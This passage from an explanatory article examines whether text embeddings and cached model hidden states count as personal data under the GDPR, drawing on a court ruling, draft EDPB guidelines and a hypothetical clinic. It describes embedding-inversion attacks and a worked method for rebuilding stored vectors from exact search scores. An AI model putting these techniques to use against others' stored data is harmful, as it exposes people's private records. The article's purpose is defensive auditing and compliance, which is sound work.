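The court held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB but not necessarily for Deloitte. For them not to be personal data for Deloitte, it must be unable to undo the coding or to identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking with other data. If a recipient passes coded data to a third party who may well be able to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for the third party. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies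 the scope of the concept* (2025), the duty to inform people depends on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, so it applied whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters.

Deloitte could read the coded comments but couldn't match them to names, because the SRB kept the key. Someone with a stolen embedding can't read it directly, but the tool they need to recover the text is the encoder, which anyone can often buy access to. Inverting a short text with vec2text cost about one cent in encoder fees at 2023 prices, so the effort is hardly disproportionate. The recovered text identifies a patient if it includes their full name, but a note that says only "patient reports a cough" might fit thousands of people.

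### The draft EU guidelines on anonymisation

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied the judgment in a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October. The draft has three criteria, and each corresponds fairly closely to a measurement that an auditor can make on embeddings:

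| Criterion | What it requires | A matching test for embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of values belongs to one person | Count how many vectors are unique |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | Embed a list of candidate texts and look for the nearest stored vector |
| No inference | Nobody can learn something about a particular person that general knowledge wouldn't provide | Invert the vectors, probe them for attributes, and subtract the score from shuffled vectors |

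Data count as anonymous if they meet all three criteria and need further analysis if they fail any of them. Embeddings would usually fail the first because different texts rarely share a vector, so the other two matter more in practice.

The third criterion excludes inferences from data about the population at large, as a shuffled control is meant to. The guidelines also suggest comparing data produced with a person's records to data produced without them, similar to the membership tests that add and remove a document. If the inference works equally well on both, it doesn't depend on that person's records.

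An average recovery rate can mislead under these rules. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, and it counts an attack as successful if it identifies even one person. It makes an exception for an attacker who guesses many salaries, gets one right and can't tell which. This exception is little help with embeddings, because an attacker can embed a reconstruction and check whether it matches the stolen vector.

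The guidelines also warn against assuming that nobody would bother to identify people, and they don't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. In one example, a research institute with strong security still counts hackers and accidental recipients among those who might obtain its data, because a leak is possible over a long period.

The law may change. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that a September 2026 draft would state that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the individual. The draft would leave the general definition of personal data alone. In *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had urged lawmakers not to adopt the changes originally proposed to that definition, saying the changes went beyond the court's rulings.

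### Weights, embeddings and hidden states

Authorities have said most about model weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (Hamburg DPA, 2024) argued that a large language model stores no personal data, so merely storing one isn't processing under the GDPR. It reasoned partly that a model handles tokens rather than whole sentences. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reports the authority's finding that the trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals".

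Other authorities disagree. The EDPB (2024) says in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous and that authorities should assess each case. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), says that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Extraction and membership tests are relevant to this dispute, but embedding inversion isn't.

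The DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, gives the clearest statement on embeddings in its guidance on retrieval systems, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The guidance says that an organisation needs a legal basis to run personal data through an embedding model and store the results in a vector database. People's rights of access, correction and deletion apply to any personal data in the database. The organisation should also check whether embedding a document still serves the purpose for which it collected the data.

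However, the DSK describes a database that stores each passage of text with its vector. Such a database contains personal data whether or not anyone can invert the vectors, so the guidance doesn't settle the status of vectors stored alone. The authorities also point out that nobody can explain exactly what an embedding's numbers mean, but this doesn't make the embedding anonymous, because an inverter can recover the text without anyone interpreting the individual numbers.

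There seems to be no comparable statement on cached hidden states. Chat services often cache the vectors computed at each position of a prompt to avoid reprocessing long conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leak of such a cache as a natural setting for their SIPIT attack. They point out that the Hamburg paper concerns training data in a model's weights, and that its reasoning doesn't apply to states computed from a user's prompt. Training mixes a huge number of texts into one set of weights, while a cache holds the states of a single prompt. Splitting the prompt into tokens doesn't protect it either, because SIPIT recovers the tokens in order.

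### Should embeddings get the same protection as text?

Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings pose the same privacy threats as the text they encode and need the same precautions. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that storing or transmitting them should carry the same legal obligations as handling raw prompts.

Others think the risk depends on the circumstances. Elaasar and Lopes ask organisations to assess the risk of inversion explicitly and to control access to stored embeddings. They also warn that a company that keeps only embeddings to minimise the data it holds may still be keeping recoverable text.

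The published results partly support this second view, since vec2text is far less likely to recover a long text exactly than a short one, and SIPIT needs more than one stored state. The Court of Justice also rejected the idea that coded data are personal in all cases and for everyone.

But the length of a text and the effort needed to recover it are weak protection, because an attacker can learn a name or a diagnosis without recovering the exact wording, and better attacks may follow. So it makes sense to protect embeddings of private text like the text itself unless there is good evidence that they reveal much less. The organisation already has rules for the text, and applying them to the embeddings is usually easier than running a convincing test. Embeddings of published product descriptions need neither the rules nor the test.

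### Known incidents and security advice

There seems to be no documented case of anyone inverting leaked vectors outside a laboratory. Elaasar and Lopes include vectors stolen from compromised storage in their threat model but don't report an actual theft.

This is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Many vector databases store the text next to the vectors, so a thief who copies the whole database doesn't need to invert anything. A thief who gets only the vectors can invert them on their own computer, and the owner would probably never find out.

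OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, included vector and embedding weaknesses in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It names inversion as one of these weaknesses and recommends fine-grained access controls, strict separation of different users' data, and logs of what the system retrieves. NIST's 2025 taxonomy is less directly useful here because it treats reconstruction as an attack on training data.

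### A clinic that stores embeddings with an outside provider

Suppose a clinic has 50,000 notes, each about 30 tokens long, and most of the notes include the patient's name. The clinic keeps the notes on its own computers and sends only their embeddings to an outside provider. When a doctor searches, the provider compares embeddings and returns the ID numbers of the best-matching notes.

The provider works on the clinic's instructions, so under the EDPB draft, the vectors' status depends on whether the clinic can identify patients. It can, so the vectors are personal data for the provider too, even if its staff couldn't invert a single one. If the clinic instead gave the vectors to a research institute that decided for itself how to use them, the institute's own means of identifying patients would count, and the answer would depend largely on inversion and candidate-list tests.

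If the clinic uses a commercial service to encode its notes, the provider receives every note as plain text, which exposes more than the vectors do. The clinic can avoid this by running a downloadable encoder on its own computers.

The most relevant measurement for deciding who gets access is how many names an attacker can recover. Vec2text recovered most full names from embeddings of clinical notes of about this length, so only people who may read the notes should be able to read the vectors. People who can only search the vectors may still be able to work them out if the service returns exact similarity scores. For vectors of length 1, each score is the dot product of the query vector and the stored vector, so the scores from 768 linearly independent queries are enough to calculate an embedding of 768 numbers.

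Suppose e has two numbers. If the query (1, 0) scores 0.8, the first number is 0.8. If the query (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × e₂ = 0.96, so the second number is 0.6. The attacker needs the same note to appear in the results for every query, which is easy if the service lets users filter by date or note number. The clinic can test this by rebuilding one of its own vectors from search scores. Returning only note numbers prevents this calculation, but the order of the results still reveals some information.

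The clinic should delete each vector when it deletes the note, and delete all the old vectors when it switches to a new encoder. The DSK notes that ordinary deletion schedules work for vector databases. Each year, the clinic can run the best current attack on the same sample of vectors to measure how much of the notes' text it recovers. If that amount rises, the clinic can shorten the retention period, but it can't do anything about copies that someone has already taken.

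**Deletion on request.** The provider can delete one patient's vectors from a vector database without touching the rest, because each entry has its own address. To check the deletion, the clinic embeds the deleted note again and searches for a match. An exact copy would have a similarity of 1, apart from rounding. The threshold has to be very close to 1, because a note that differs only in the surname can score almost as high. Some databases hide a deleted entry from searches before erasing it, and backups may still contain it, so the clinic also needs the provider to confirm that these copies have been erased. If the clinic fine-tuned a model on the notes, deleting the vectors doesn't change the model's weights, so the model needs a separate membership test.

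If someone steals the vectors, the GDPR requires the provider to tell the clinic without undue delay. The clinic has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the clinic must also tell the patients. Training an inverter can take most of those 72 hours, so the clinic should run the name-recovery and candidate-list tests when it sets up the system and keep the results.

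Even if a test attack recovers none of 300 notes, that may not justify keeping quiet about the theft, because the same attack could still recover about 500 of the clinic's 50,000 notes. The GDPR excuses an organisation from telling the people affected if a measure such as encryption has made the data unintelligible to the thief. An embedding alone probably doesn't qualify, because it has no secret key and anyone with the encoder can test guesses against it. The clinic would have a much stronger case if the provider had also encrypted the vectors and the thief didn't get the key.
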